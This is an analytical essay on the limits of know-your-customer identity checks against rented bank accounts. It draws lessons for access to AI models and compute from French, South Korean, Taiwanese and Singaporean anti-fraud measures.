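# Rented accounts and the limits of identity checks: what banks' experience means for access to AI models and compute

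## What an identity check establishes, and what a rented account changes

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks and some other businesses to establish who their customers are and keep that information current. Their main purpose is to make it harder to move criminal money under a false or borrowed name. The most familiar part is the onboarding check, when the bank examines an applicant's identity document and checks that it belongs to the applicant. The person or company that passes becomes the account holder.

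The person who holds an account may not be the person who controls it. Someone with a genuine passport and a clean record can open a bank account and then lend, rent or sell it. The result is a rented account, whose holder the bank has correctly identified but whose controller it has never met. Banks call an account that receives and passes on criminal money a mule account. Many mule accounts are rented, though some are opened with stolen or invented identities. Companies that sell access to AI models, or that rent out the computing power of AI chips ("compute"), face the same problem, and some of them now check identities too. Banks have dealt with it for much longer.

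### The steps of a bank's check

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the text as FATF's Caribbean sister body publishes it, sets out what a bank must do. In order, the steps are:

1. The bank identifies the customer. American banks, under the rules that FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, explains, collect a name, a date of birth, an address and a government number such as a social security number.
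2. The bank verifies that identity against reliable and independent documents or data.
3. If the customer is a company, the bank finds the beneficial owner, meaning the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, and takes reasonable measures to verify that person's identity as well.
4. The bank establishes what the account is for and what kind of use to expect.
5. For as long as the account stays open, the bank compares transactions with what it knows of the customer, and keeps its records up to date.

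A bank that cannot complete these steps should refuse to open the account, or end the relationship, and should consider reporting the customer as suspicious.

The bank carries out steps 1 to 4 when the account is opened, though the standard allows a short delay for some kinds of business. After that, the bank may rely on those checks and need not identify the customer again at every transaction unless it comes to doubt the earlier information. CFATF's two examples of what might raise such a doubt are a suspicion of money laundering and a material change in how the account operates that does not fit the customer's profile. The second is close to a description of an account changing hands, but the bank will notice such a change only if step 5 works.

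The standard also requires the bank to identify anyone who acts on a customer's behalf, such as a bookkeeper who makes payments for a shop, and to confirm that the customer has authorised them. This covers people who tell the bank they are acting for the customer. When a controller instead logs in with the holder's own password, the bank's systems treat that person as the holder.

Step 3 comes closest to identifying who is really in charge. Under FinCEN's definition, a company's beneficial owners are anyone who owns 25% or more of it, directly or through other companies, and one person with significant responsibility for managing it, such as the chief executive. Every company customer therefore has between one and five beneficial owners. Indirect stakes are added together. In FinCEN's worked example, Betty holds 20% of the customer through one company and 16⅔% through another, and the total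 of 36⅔% makes her a beneficial owner. Two other investors, with 16⅔% each, fall below the threshold.

FinCEN wants banks to identify the ultimate owners at this step, not "nominees" or "straw men". But the bank gets the names from whoever opens the account for the company. It need not investigate the ownership structure, and it may rely on the answer unless it knows of facts that call the answer into question. Since February 2026, American banks may also skip the step when an existing company customer opens another account, unless such facts have come up or the bank's own risk procedures call for it. In effect, the bank verifies Betty's identity but takes the company's word that she owns the shares. The American rule has no equivalent step for a student who opens a personal account, because it covers only companies and other legal entities.

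### What the opening check proves

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, applies to federal agencies and the firms that verify identities for them. It divides an identity check into three steps. In resolution, the service collects enough evidence to single out one person among all those it serves. In validation, it confirms that the documents are genuine and the details accurate. In verification, it confirms that the applicant is the documents' owner, for instance by comparing the applicant's face with a passport photo. After these steps comes enrolment, when the service opens the account and links it to the password, device or key the holder will use to log in.

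The guidelines set three levels of strictness. At the highest, a trained agent must attend the check, either in the same room or over video at a kiosk that the service controls, and the service must keep a biometric sample from the applicant. Each higher level gives more confidence that the person present at the check is the person on the document, but none establishes who will use the account later.

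After enrolment, the service checks only a password or a device, and admits whoever presents it. NIST's companion volume on logging in describes many ways an attacker can steal these credentials, copy them or trick someone into giving them up, and it lists remedies for most of them. It has no remedy for holders who cooperate with the attacker, and NIST concedes that "virtually nothing can be done from an authentication perspective" to prevent such collusion. An earlier edition, which OpenID Foundation Japan hosts, set the problem aside by assuming that the holder was not colluding.

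The check made when an account is opened has the same gap. Temoshok and colleagues list seven threats to it, including forged documents, stolen identities and fake video feeds, but not a willing holder who hands over the account afterwards. The nearest entry is social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a real applicant, perhaps by posing as an employer, into sending identity documents or completing the check. Agents at the strictest level must be trained to spot signs of manipulation or coercion, so an attended check may well catch a recruit who is visibly acting on someone's instructions. It cannot catch a customer who opens an account for ordinary reasons and decides a year later to sell it.

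### Five situations

"Someone else is using the account" can describe at least five situations, and the table gives an invented example of each. A "perfect" check here means one that never accepts a forged document or made-up record and never mistakes one face for another.

| Situation | Example | Would a perfect check of document and face at opening stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rented account | A student opens a bank account in her own name and sells the login to a stranger. | No |
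| Stolen identity | A man applies with another man's passport. | Yes |
| Invented identity | A fraudster applies as a person who does not exist, with forged papers. | Yes |
| Hijacked account | A fake bank website tricks a customer into typing her password, and a thief logs in with it. | No, because the theft comes later |
| Nominee company | A company's director opens an account in its name and takes orders from an owner whom nobody has declared. | No, if the director is who he says he is |

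An identity check catches someone using a stolen passport because the face is wrong, and an invented person because no genuine record supports the papers. Both frauds depend on a false claim about who the applicant is, which is what the check tests. The student's passport is genuine and her face matches it, so a more accurate check would not stop her. If she already plans to sell the account, she lies at step 4 about why she wants it, and an identity document cannot show whether her reason is true. If she decides to sell later, nothing she told the bank was false when she opened the account.

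A better identity check could still change the market for accounts. Once stolen and invented identities stop working, a criminal who needs a hundred accounts has to find and pay a hundred real people. That would probably make accounts scarcer and more expensive, which is a benefit. But a larger share of the remaining bad accounts would be rented ones, which the check cannot catch.

Hijacked and rented accounts look much the same at login, since in both cases a stranger presents valid credentials. But a hijacking victim wants her account back and is likely to complain once she notices, while someone who rents out an account has a reason to keep quiet. Measures that rely on the account holder's cooperation, such as a phone alert when a new device logs in, therefore help against hijacking but do little against rental.

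A nominee company resembles a rented account because a real, correctly identified party holds the account for someone hidden. The difference is that KYC rules require banks to ask companies who owns them, so a nominee arrangement usually needs a false declaration as well as a willing front. Investigators can later try to disprove the declaration, but it is little help to the bank at the start if the bank is allowed to accept the company's answer.

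Sources on financial crime often fail to distinguish these situations. *Report on the prevention of the use of rebound accounts* (2025), from the French banking supervisor ACPR, lists short-lived companies, purchased companies, stolen identities, fake identities and mules together as ways criminals obtain accounts. It defines mules as initially legitimate customers who lend or sell their accounts, which makes these rented accounts in the strict sense. ACPR could not determine how often criminals used each technique, even though the 13 institutions in its study had identified €661 million of suspicious incoming transfers in 2023. A total for criminal accounts may therefore include both accounts that a better check at opening would have stopped and accounts that it would not have.

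### The forms of AI access

Most users of a leading AI model reach it through an account. The model runs in a data centre, and these users never have a copy of it.

The simplest form of access is a chat subscription, in which one person pays a fee and types to the model on a website or in an app. It is the closest equivalent to a personal bank account. The contract with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, forbids subscribers to share their login details or make the account available to anyone else.

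Software uses a model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program call on another. An API key is a secret string that gives a program access to the model and charges the use to an account. Anthropic's help pages compare the key to a credit card number, since anyone who obtains it can run up charges on the owner's account. Developers often leak keys by accident when they publish code that contains them, and a stranger who finds one can hijack the account without breaking into anything.

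Companies usually register once, as an organisation, and then add their staff. OpenAI advises teams to divide their work into projects, each with its own members, keys, spending controls and usage records (*Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?*). The organisation then holds the account, and dozens of people may legitimately use it.

A cloud account gives access to compute itself. The customer rents chips in a data centre and runs its own software on them, which might train a new model or run an existing one. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the provider sees little of this. It has billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is running, from which it could probably work out how much computing a job has used and whether the job was training a large model. It would need direct access to the customer's code and data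 to establish finer details, such as what data went into the training. Heim and colleagues still consider compute providers well placed to verify customers' identities, and governments have since taken up proposals for them to do so.

The last group is resellers, which buy access and sell it on, some with the AI company's approval. A proxy reseller passes its customers' requests to the model through accounts that the reseller controls, so the AI company never sees the customers. MITRE's *AI Service Proxies*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes commercial services that spread their traffic over different accounts and several cloud platforms, which makes malicious use hard to detect and block. Some of the accounts behind such services have been hijacked, so resold access does not prove that accounts were rented.

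A bank can initially presume that the holder of a personal account is the person using it. For an API key, that presumption is often wrong from the first day. The key lets a program call the model with nobody at the keyboard, and the program commonly serves other people. Suppose a company builds a homework helper on a model and sends in the questions of ten thousand pupils under its own key. The company is the account holder, and the AI company has identified none of the pupils, even though the key is being used as intended.

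The company between the AI provider and the pupils is responsible for knowing who the pupils are. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers that their users should generally register and log in, and that requiring a credit card or an identity card reduces the risk further. It also recommends, but does not require, a "safety identifier", a scrambled code that the developer attaches to each user's requests so that abuse can be traced to one individual without OpenAI learning the name. Anthropic's terms for schools divide responsibility in a similar way. The school has its own users, is responsible for all activity under its account, and may not resell the service without express approval.

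This delegation has limits. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* states that sharing keys breaks the terms of use and that every team member should have a separate key. A developer may offer the model's service through software it runs, and may add colleagues to its organisation, but it may not share the key itself. The permitted and forbidden arrangements can look alike to the AI company, because both produce requests under a valid key on behalf of people it has never identified. A stranger operating a student's bank account is a warning sign in itself, but a thousand strangers behind one API key may be using either a popular app or a proxy reseller, and their number alone isn't enough to tell which.

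### The argument for monitoring

These facts suggest an argument about where banks, AI companies and compute providers should put their effort. It runs as follows:

1. The onboarding check examines only the account holder, at the time of the check.
2. Where accounts are valuable to people who cannot or will not open their own, some correctly identified holders will rent theirs out.
3. The controller of a rented account leaves no trace in the holder's documents, and the controller's conduct shows only once the account is in use.
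4. Ongoing monitoring should therefore carry more weight than the onboarding check.

The first premise follows from the way the check works, though a trained agent may sometimes notice a nervous recruit. The second depends on how many people will sell access to their accounts, and at what price. A steady supply at a low price would undermine the check as a barrier, whereas a handful of sellers would only be a nuisance. The third is true, but conduct that shows only when an account is used may still be hard to see clearly. A bank can compare a payment with the customer's stated income or trade, but an AI company often has no similar baseline for a key that serves thousands of people, and a compute provider cannot read the code it is running.

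Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if extra effort on monitoring catches more harmful use than the same effort on the first check, after accounting for the honest customers each one delays or wrongly shuts out. Monitoring also depends on the first check, because at step 5 the bank compares the account's activity with what it learned at steps 1 to 4. If that information was incomplete or false, the comparison will be poor.

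## France: accounts that received the proceeds of fraud

The French banking supervisor, ACPR, has collected data on how banks check new customers and on what happens to their accounts afterwards. In 2024 it used data from 2022 and 2023 to study what it calls rebound accounts, which criminals use to receive money from a victim and quickly send it on. ACPR dated its report July 2025 and published it that December.

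The supervisor had noticed that French accounts were increasingly used in fraud. Until 2018, more than two-thirds of the money in fraudulent transfers from French victims went abroad. By 2023, 65% went to accounts in France.

### How the supervisor chose institutions and cases

The central bank asked a dozen large banks where fraudsters had sent their customers' money in 2022. ACPR used the answers to select 13 institutions under its supervision. It chose those that had received at least 1% of the reported total, and the ten where fraudulent transfers made up the largest share of all incoming transfers. Among those ten, the share ranged from 0.1% to 2.5%, against a French average of about 0.001%. The results therefore describe the most exposed part of French banking. Three of the 13 institutions work mainly through branches, and the other ten mainly online.

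Each institution supplied two years of statistics, a description of its controls, and details of the 50 customers with the largest total of recall requests in 2023, making 650 cases in all. In a recall request, the victim's bank asks the receiving bank to return a transfer.

The 650 cases are thus the worst ones, not a random sample. Individuals held 91% of all the accounts that received suspicious transfers at the 13 institutions, but only 61% of the 650; companies held the rest. The average suspicious transfer was €7,071 in the 650 cases and €873 overall. Each institution contributed 50 cases regardless of size, so small institutions count as much as large ones.

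### Suspicious transfers and closed accounts

The 13 institutions identified €661 million of suspicious incoming transfers in 2023, 45% more than the €457 million of 2022. The number of customers who received at least one such transfer rose by 31%, from 101,000 to 133,000. These figures include payments that thieves made from victims' accounts and payments that victims made themselves after a scammer deceived them.

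Each institution decided which transfers were suspicious, so some of the increase could reflect better detection. ACPR compared the institutions' total with an outside estimate, based on crime statistics and victim surveys, that French victims sent scammers about €1.3 billion by transfer in 2023. If the 13 institutions received about half of that, as the central bank's survey suggests, their reported total is plausible, but the comparison doesn't support the growth rate.

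In 2023 the institutions ended 71,274 customer relationships on suspicion that an account had received the proceeds of fraud. That was 0.17% of their customers, few enough that even a fairly accurate detection system could flag more honest customers than guilty ones.

Most of the accounts that received suspicious money were new. Of the customers who received a suspicious transfer in 2023, 43% had joined that year and 27% the year before. About 33% of account closures came within three months of opening, and 32% came after more than a year. At the retail banks, more than half of closures came after the first year, while several other institutions reported that about half or more came within three months.

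### Whether late closures point to rented accounts

ACPR says the retail banks' late closures may be a sign that genuine customers had handed over their accounts. This makes sense, because a criminal who opens an account under a false name has little reason to wait. Few of the accounts had been idle until a criminal needed them. The first outgoing payment came within 15 days of opening in 44% of the 650 cases, and after more than a year in only 1.7%.

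Slow detection could also explain some of the late closures, since a bank might take a year to notice an account that was criminal from the start. It is unlikely to explain all of them, because 30% of the customers who received a suspicious transfer in 2023 had joined in 2021 or earlier and had therefore been customers for more than a year when that transfer arrived.

Criminal money can also reach an old account whose holder has not rented it out. A thief may have hijacked the account. ACPR mentions third parties who use remote-access software, with or without the customer's consent. Criminals also buy existing companies, which may already have bank accounts. In 32 of the 650 cases, the institution did not suspect the customer of any illicit activity. Some account holders had only sold goods or services that launderers used to move money.

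The comparison between retail banks and other institutions is also weak because it uses shares of closures, not numbers of accounts. Suppose two banks each close 100 long-standing accounts a year because customers have sold them. The first bank also admits 300 applicants with false papers and closes their accounts within three months. Late closures make up 25% of the first bank's total and 100% of the second's, although customers sold the same number of accounts at each. The retail banks may resemble the second bank simply because they admit fewer fraudulent applicants. Their customers may also have been with them longer. Eight of the 13 institutions increased their customer numbers by more than 20% in a year, and a bank whose customers are mostly new cannot have many late closures.

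Early closures are also hard to interpret, because a student may open an account to sell it immediately and the bank may close it within weeks. The 32% figure is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of rented accounts, and the study has no other measure of how common each technique was. The closure dates do show that much of the problem comes to light long after the opening check.

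### What the institutions learned at opening

Institutions had taken on 72% of the 650 customers remotely. They generally had to combine at least two of the ways French law allows for verifying a remote applicant's identity. Eight institutions paired a copy of an identity document with a first payment from another account in the customer's name, and six of them added a further check. ACPR found that some institutions had collected only the document. It also warned that the first payment is weak evidence if the other bank identified the customer badly.

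One institution discovered several cases of deepfakes (AI-generated images or video of a person) and suspended the affected account-opening process until it had fixed the fault. A customer who rents out a genuine account does not need a deepfake to pass the identity check.

Institutions had taken on the remaining 28% of customers face to face. Meeting the customer is therefore not enough to prevent abuse, but this figure can't be used to compare the risk of accounts opened in branches with that of accounts opened remotely. The supervisor took 50 cases from every institution, so the three that work mainly through branches automatically supplied almost a quarter of the total.

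Financial information is more useful against rented accounts because a bank can compare it with later payments. The institutions had asked individuals about their income in 68% of cases, but held supporting documents in only about 15%. For companies, they had recorded turnover in 52% of cases and obtained evidence of it in 18%. Even an unverified answer could have been useful, because more than a quarter of the individuals who had stated an income received suspicious transfers worth over five times what they expected to earn while the account existed.

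The institutions also gave each customer a risk rating, but before the first alert they had rated fewer than a third of the 650 as very high risk. Most were recent customers, and about 80% of the companies were newly established. ACPR concluded that institutions were underestimating the risk when they opened accounts, and so were asking for too little information.

Some institutions opened accounts in ten minutes or less, and six spent under €12 per customer on the process. Institutions with very low rates of suspicious transfers took at least 20 minutes. The extra time may have helped, but these institutions may also have had different customers and products. The supervisor did not separate the effects.

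### How quickly the institutions reacted

An institution's own software or staff raised the first alert in 65% of the 650 cases. The other alerts came from outside, most often through a recall request, which a victim's bank sends only after the money has left.

After the first recall request, institutions took an average of 29 days to report the customer to Tracfin, France's financial intelligence unit, and 65 days to close the account. Three institutions closed accounts in 10 to 23 days on average, while four took three months or more. Institutions had filed no suspicion report on 36% of the accounts they closed after a recall request.

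By then much of the money was hard to recover. About 60% of the money that ACPR followed through the 650 customers' accounts had gone abroad, almost all of it to other EU countries or Britain. Victims got back 31% of the sums covered by recall requests. Across all customers of the 13 institutions, only 8.9% of suspicious incoming money was returned or seized. The best institutions stopped a third of it and the worst less than 4%, so institutions had plenty of room to improve after the opening check.

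### Recommended signals and controls

The supervisor drew its recommendations from practices that institutions described and from its own review. It gives no measurement of how much fraud each recommendation prevents.

A change in a customer's device or login location may show that someone else has taken over the account. Honest customers also travel and buy new phones, so ACPR advises banks to review an account when such a change coincides with other warning signs. Some institutions repeat the identity check when a customer connects from a new device. This mainly helps against hijackers, but it may also make renting less convenient, because whoever controls the account needs the holder to remain available for these checks.

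Transaction ceilings limit how much money can pass through an account before the bank notices. ACPR favours lower ceilings in the first months and ceilings that match the customer's verified income or business, with staff approval for larger payments. Limits on new accounts suit the largest cases, in which 70% of the accounts were less than a year old. They do little about a customer who sells a five-year-old account, unless the ceiling also reflects that customer's income. Some institutions with the highest transfer limits also had very high rates of suspicious transfers and stopped very little of the money. This fits ACPR's advice, although other weaknesses at those institutions could also explain it.

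When a bank finds one suspicious account, ACPR recommends searching for others with similar features, such as the same owners or representatives, devices, locations, contact details, opening dates, and sources or destinations of money. Checking only the same customer's other accounts would often find nothing, because three-quarters of the 650 customers had just one account. But 4% had at least 20, and two companies had 68 each. Banks still need to investigate a shared feature, since members of one family may use the same computer and address.

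The supervisor also advises banks to suspend high-risk outgoing payments until staff have reviewed them. Almost all the institutions could block some payments automatically, but they had fewer rules that could stop instant transfers. Partly for this reason, their limits on instant transfers were often much lower. Suspending payments inconveniences honest customers too, and ACPR does not report how many legitimate payments the institutions delayed.

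Several institutions expected machine learning to find suspicious payments faster than fixed rules, which criminals learn to avoid. Of the institutions that used it, one had the lowest payment-fraud rate in the sample, but others had some of the highest.

### Displacement between banks

Before the wider study, ACPR had inspected about half a dozen institutions that were receiving large amounts of suspicious money. When some institutions corrected their weaknesses, the criminal flows moved to others, so ACPR then examined 13 at the same time. It does not name the institutions or say how much money moved, so the evidence for this shift is ACPR's own account, not a published measurement.

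The figures for 2022 and 2023 are consistent with that explanation. Suspicious transfers at least doubled at six institutions and rose more than fivefold at some newly established ones, while they fell by 8% or more at some others. But the total for the 13 institutions rose by €204 million, so movement among them cannot explain the whole increase. Rapid growth in customer numbers probably also contributed.

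Displacement makes it hard to judge a control from one bank's results. A bank that tightens its checks may see its own fraud figures fall sharply while victims lose almost as much as before through accounts at other banks. A supervisor has to look at those banks too to know whether the control reduced fraud.

The problem has grown since the study. The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of France's payment-security observatory (OSMP) puts transfer fraud at €485 million in 2025, up 37% in a year. Fraudsters used accounts opened in France more, and the fraud rate on domestic transfers rose by 45%. The supervisor's study gave a higher total, €661 million, but it counted a wider range of fraud, so the two figures do not show a decline.

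France now requires banks to share their suspicions about accounts through a national file, which the central bank opened on 7 May 2026 (Banque de France, *Lancement de la plateforme des IBAN suspects*, 2026). Under the rules in *Foire aux questions sur le FNC-RF* (Banque de France, 2026), a bank that suspects an account reports its number, and the other banks update their copies of the file at least once a day. The bank that holds the account must investigate without delay and label it, for example as fraudulent, legitimate or belonging to a merchant. No bank has to block a payment because of the file, and each report expires after 13 months.

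The file contains account numbers but not the holders' names. A bank can use it to see when a customer is about to pay into a suspect account elsewhere, which makes that account less useful to a criminal. The bank cannot use it to check directly whether a new applicant has just lost an account at another bank for selling it.

After four weeks, banks and other payment firms had reported about 15,000 accounts, and the institutions holding them had confirmed 1,250 as fraudulent, according to Banque de France's *Compte rendu de la réunion du 11 juin 2026* (2026). The unconfirmed reports were not necessarily mistaken. Only 26 of the more than 200 firms or banking groups expected to take part had connected to the file, and only ten were active.

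The file may eventually show how common some of the techniques are. The order that governs it, the Ministère de l'Économie's *Arrêté du 24 avril 2026 définissant les modalités techniques de fonctionnement* (2026), requires the bank holding an account to declare any identity theft it detects. According to the Banque de France's *Partage d'IBAN douteux* (2026), the file's steering committee agreed to add a label for identity theft from the launch date. The label should help to separate stolen identities from other cases, but none of the labels named so far distinguishes an account its holder sold from one a thief hijacked.

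## South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore: stricter opening checks and penalties for lending an account

The French measures mostly concern accounts that criminals are already using. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore have also tried to stop people from handing over their accounts. Korean banks ask new customers to show why they need an account, and put low limits on many new accounts. All three countries punish people who hand over bank accounts, but people who lend AI accounts face no such penalty.

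A stricter opening check can turn away an applicant who has no ordinary use for an account, but it does nothing about a customer who opened one ten years ago and needs money now. A penalty can affect that customer too, by making the sale less attractive or by raising the price she asks. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need counts of the new and old accounts used in fraud, before and after each measure. Much of the evidence from the three countries consists of yearly totals of suspicious accounts, which don't provide this breakdown.

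### South Korea: proof of purpose and low limits

South Korea's Electronic Financial Transactions Act bans both transferring and acquiring a "means of access" to an account. In a translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, the term covers any means or information used to request an electronic transaction, including bank cards and passwords. A holder who hands over a card and the dealer who collects it therefore both commit an offence. As the Act is worded, the transfer itself is the offence, so prosecutors need not show that the holder took part in any fraud that followed.

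Actual sentences can be far below the maximum. In one appeal judgment in the legal database LegalEngine, from a time when the maximum was three years in prison, the court reduced the defendant's fine from 2 million won to 1.5 million, roughly US$1,000. One judgment does not show what courts usually impose, but someone offered money for a bank card may reasonably care more about the likely fine than about a prison term that few first offenders serve.

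When a customer opens an account, the bank checks what it is for, which banks elsewhere often do with only a box on a form. A new customer might produce an employment contract to show that she needs an account for her wages. If she has no such document, the bank can give her an account with a low daily transfer limit. The limit makes the account less useful to a criminal and presumably lowers its price. It also inconveniences honest people who have no paperwork, such as a student without a job.

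A customer who passes a check at opening can still sell the account later. The rules also don't affect accounts opened before they existed, so dealers have a reason to look for older accounts.

Figures from the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), the Korean regulator, show fraud rising in spite of these measures. Asia Business Daily's *49,012 Cases Last Year, Up 47% from 2021* (2025) gives the number of requests to suspend payments on fraud-related accounts at five major banks and three internet banks:

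| Period | Requests |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 33,395 |
| 2022 | 40,525 |
| 2023 | 42,764 |
| 2024 | 49,012 |
| January to April 2025 | 25,502 |

At the pace of early 2025, the year's total would have passed 76,000. The Korea Times reports a narrower count in *Fraud-linked bank accounts surge despite regulator's warning*. Accounts linked to fraud at nine banks rose to more than 7,700 in one quarter, from 3,784 in the same quarter a year earlier.

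The rise shows that the opening checks and the ban together were not enough to bring the problem down, but it does not prove that the checks failed. Banks were already applying them in 2021, so the series has no earlier period for comparison. Fraud might have risen faster without the checks, and victims may also have become quicker to report it. The totals also do not separate rented accounts from hijacked accounts or accounts in stolen names.

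Financial News' *Internet Banks Targeted by Criminals for Easy Account Opening* (2026) compares four large commercial banks with three internet banks, where customers can open accounts without visiting a branch. Over six years, fraudulent accounts increased at both groups but grew faster at the internet banks. Easy remote opening is a plausible cause, but the internet banks were also gaining customers quickly. One of them, Toss Bank, only opened in 2021, so every kind of account there would have grown quickly.

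There is better evidence that criminals changed the type of account they used. In 2024 the FSS (금융감독원) and the police issued a joint alert, *자유적금계좌 악용 온라인 중고거래 사기 소비자경보 발령!*, about fraudsters who pretended to sell second-hand goods online and took payment into instalment savings accounts, which customers could still open freely. The regulator told buyers to meet sellers in person or use a protected payment service, and to be especially careful if a seller gave them a savings account number.

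Fraudsters appear to have moved from a product with strict opening checks to one without them. Some of them may have opened the savings accounts themselves, so the alert is not evidence about renting. It also does not show whether dealers in ordinary accounts switched from new accounts to existing ones, and neither do the yearly totals, because they do not divide the accounts by age.

### Taiwan: an official warning, then a crime

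Taiwan concentrated on the account holder. Prosecutors used to charge people who lent accounts with aiding fraud or money laundering, and some escaped punishment because nobody could prove they had meant to help. An amendment to the Money Laundering Control Act, in force since 16 June 2023, made it unlawful in itself to hand over an account without a legitimate reason. The rule, now Article 22 of the Act, covers accounts at banks, cryptocurrency platforms and payment firms.

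The law professor 詹 (2026) explains in *銀行帳戶交付他人使用之行政責任* that a person breaks Taiwan's rule against lending an account only when the holder loses control of it to someone else. Giving a friend an account number so that he can repay a debt is lawful. So is giving a relative a card and PIN to withdraw cash for the holder, because the money is still the holder's own. Holders can also lose control while keeping the card. The police department of the city of Taichung, 臺中市政府警察局, in *臺中市詐騙防制專案報告* (2026), treats such holders as having provided their accounts if they move money as someone else directs.

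The consequences depend on what the holder did:

| Conduct | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Handing over one or two accounts, unpaid, with no warning in the past five years | A written police warning and five years of account restrictions |
| Handing over any account for payment | The same, plus criminal prosecution |
| Handing over three or more accounts | The same, plus criminal prosecution |
| Doing it again within five years of a warning | Criminal prosecution |

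The maximum criminal penalty is three years in prison or a fine of NT$1 million, about US$31,000, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Officials describe the system as "administrative first, criminal later", but 詹 points out that someone who sells an account or hands over three at once can receive the warning and the criminal penalty together. A warning alone is therefore mostly for people who gave up an account without being paid, many of whom were hoping for a job or a loan.

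The legislature created a separate offence for account dealers. In its reasons for the amendment, 立法院's *洗錢防制法* (2023), it pointed out that banks must check customers before opening accounts, and that anyone who collects accounts from people who have passed is circumventing the check. Police also had no offence with which to charge gang members caught with collected accounts that had not yet received any criminal money. Under the new offence, a collector who pays for accounts, advertises for them, or obtains them by threats or deception faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$30 million.

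For most holders, the restrictions matter more than the warning. The Ministry of Justice (法務部) described them in *洗錢防制法子法3月1日正式上路* (2024), when they took effect that March. For five years, a warned person may transfer up to NT$10,000 (about US$310) a day from each bank account and withdraw up to the same amount. They cannot use online banking, and banks may refuse to serve them at the counter or open new accounts for them. Cryptocurrency platforms must close their accounts.

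These limits may deter people who know they could lose online banking for five years. They also make a warned person's accounts worth little to a criminal, even if the warning hasn't frightened the holder. Unlike an entry in the French file of suspect accounts, the restrictions apply to the person at every bank, so the next bank considers the holder's past conduct when deciding whether to open an account.

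### What Taiwan's figures measure

Two Taiwanese counts are easy to confuse, partly because English-language reports call both "warning accounts". One counts official warnings to people who have handed over an account. The other counts accounts that banks flag and freeze when the police report that the accounts have received money from a fraud. A flagged account may belong to someone who rented it out, but it may also belong to someone whose account was hijacked or to an honest seller.

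By May 2026 the police had issued 124,617 official warnings, according to the Taipei Times (2026), or about one for every 190 residents in less than three years. The police have used the rule widely, but the number of warnings is not evidence of whether it deters people, because warnings could eventually fall either because the rule worked or because the police stopped looking for violations.

A rough comparison suggests that the number of warnings had not fallen sharply by the third year. The national total averages about 43,000 a year. Taichung has about an eighth of Taiwan's population, so its share would be a little over 5,000. Its police issued 5,038 warnings in 2025. If the city is typical, either people handed over accounts in 2025 about as often as the average since 2023, or they did so less often and the police found a larger share of them. The 5,038 warnings came from 7,908 cases,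 so the Taichung police issued no warning in more than a third of the cases they considered.

AI News NQ Analysis' *FSC* (2026), a machine-written summary of an announcement by Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC), puts the number of flagged accounts at 143,000 at the end of March 2026. The total had fallen steadily since April 2025, when the regulator began to measure banks against set indicators. The decline began almost two years after the new offence and a year after the five-year restrictions, so better monitoring by banks seems the likelier explanation, though a penalty may need time to become widely known.

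Reports of fraud followed a similar course, peaking at the end of 2024 and easing during 2025. In the first two months of 2026 they were 7.5% lower nationally than a year earlier, and the sums lost were 25.5% lower. The Taichung police credit a separate anti-fraud law of July 2024, which placed duties on banks, telephone companies and online platforms. Because so many measures were in force at once, the national figures do not show the separate effect of punishing account holders.

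The Taichung police report that fraud gangs turned increasingly to accounts held by foreigners as controls on accounts and phone numbers tightened and the public grew more careful. This is indirect evidence that the controls had an effect, because gangs would have had little reason to switch if Taiwanese accounts had remained as easy to get. The police do not say how large the shift was or which control caused it.

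Penalties deter least when the account holder is leaving the country. Five years of restrictions in Taiwan mean little to a migrant worker who is about to go home for good and may be glad to sell an account he no longer needs. In February 2026 the FSC therefore told banks to treat the accounts of foreigners who leave in certain circumstances as high-risk, and to freeze those they suspect after a review, according to Focus Taiwan's *Banks may freeze suspected 'mule' accounts of foreigners after departure* (2026).

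### Singapore: making carelessness an offence

Between 2020 and 2022, scammers used more than 19,000 money mules and 38,000 bank accounts in Singapore, according to the Singapore Police Force. Many mules said they had not known where the money came from, and prosecutors struggled to prove otherwise.

Parliament responded in May 2023 by lowering the degree of fault that prosecutors must prove. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Amendments to the Computer Misuse Act* (2024) lists the resulting offences, which took effect on 8 February 2024. They include "rash" and "negligent" money laundering and, in certain circumstances, helping another person keep the proceeds of crime.

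According to the minister Josephine Teo, a person commits the rash form of the offence if they have some suspicions about a transaction but go ahead without making further enquiries (Mothership, 2023). The maximum penalty for the rash form is five years in prison, a fine of S$250,000, or both. A person can be negligent without suspecting anything, if the warning signs were plain enough that a reasonable person would have noticed them. For example, a student who accepts S$500 from a stranger to receive a payment and pass it on is rash if she wonders whether the money is stolen and carries on. If the thought never occurs to her, a court may still find her negligent.

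Two more offences concern Singpass, the national digital identity that residents use to log in to government and many private services. One covers people who disclose their own Singpass credentials to facilitate a crime, and the other covers people who obtain or supply someone else's. Lending these credentials can do more damage than lending a bank card, because banks accept Singpass as proof of identity. A controller who has them may be able to pass a bank's identity check as the real holder and open new accounts, as well as use existing ones.

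The new offences have led to prosecutions. campus.sg's *Singpass Scams*, an article on young Singaporeans who become money mules, reports that in September 2024 prosecutors charged 40 people with selling Singpass details or taking part in money laundering. An official advisory panel on sentencing has since recommended substantial prison terms for misusing the credentials. Singapore has also made caning a possible penalty and restricts suspected mules' access to some services.

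Like Taiwan's five-year limits, such restrictions reduce what a suspect can lend again, whether or not the suspect fears prosecution. Caning can only work by deterrence. If a country introduces both and the number of mules then falls, the fall alone will not be enough to tell which measure caused it.

The police count of 19,000 mules shows how large the problem was before the law changed, and the figure of 40 people charged in September 2024 measures enforcement. Neither shows how many people refused to lend an account because of the new offences. Singapore's figures are even less useful for judging checks at account opening, because the 2023 amendments changed the law for account holders but did not change banks' identity checks.

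### Deceived, young and poor account holders

Critics object that these penalties fall on the lowest-level participants in a fraud. Dealers recruit account holders through job advertisements and loan offers, which appeal to people who are short of money, and many who respond do not understand what they are agreeing to. The organisers are often abroad, whereas the bank has the account holder's name and address on file, so the holder is easier to find.

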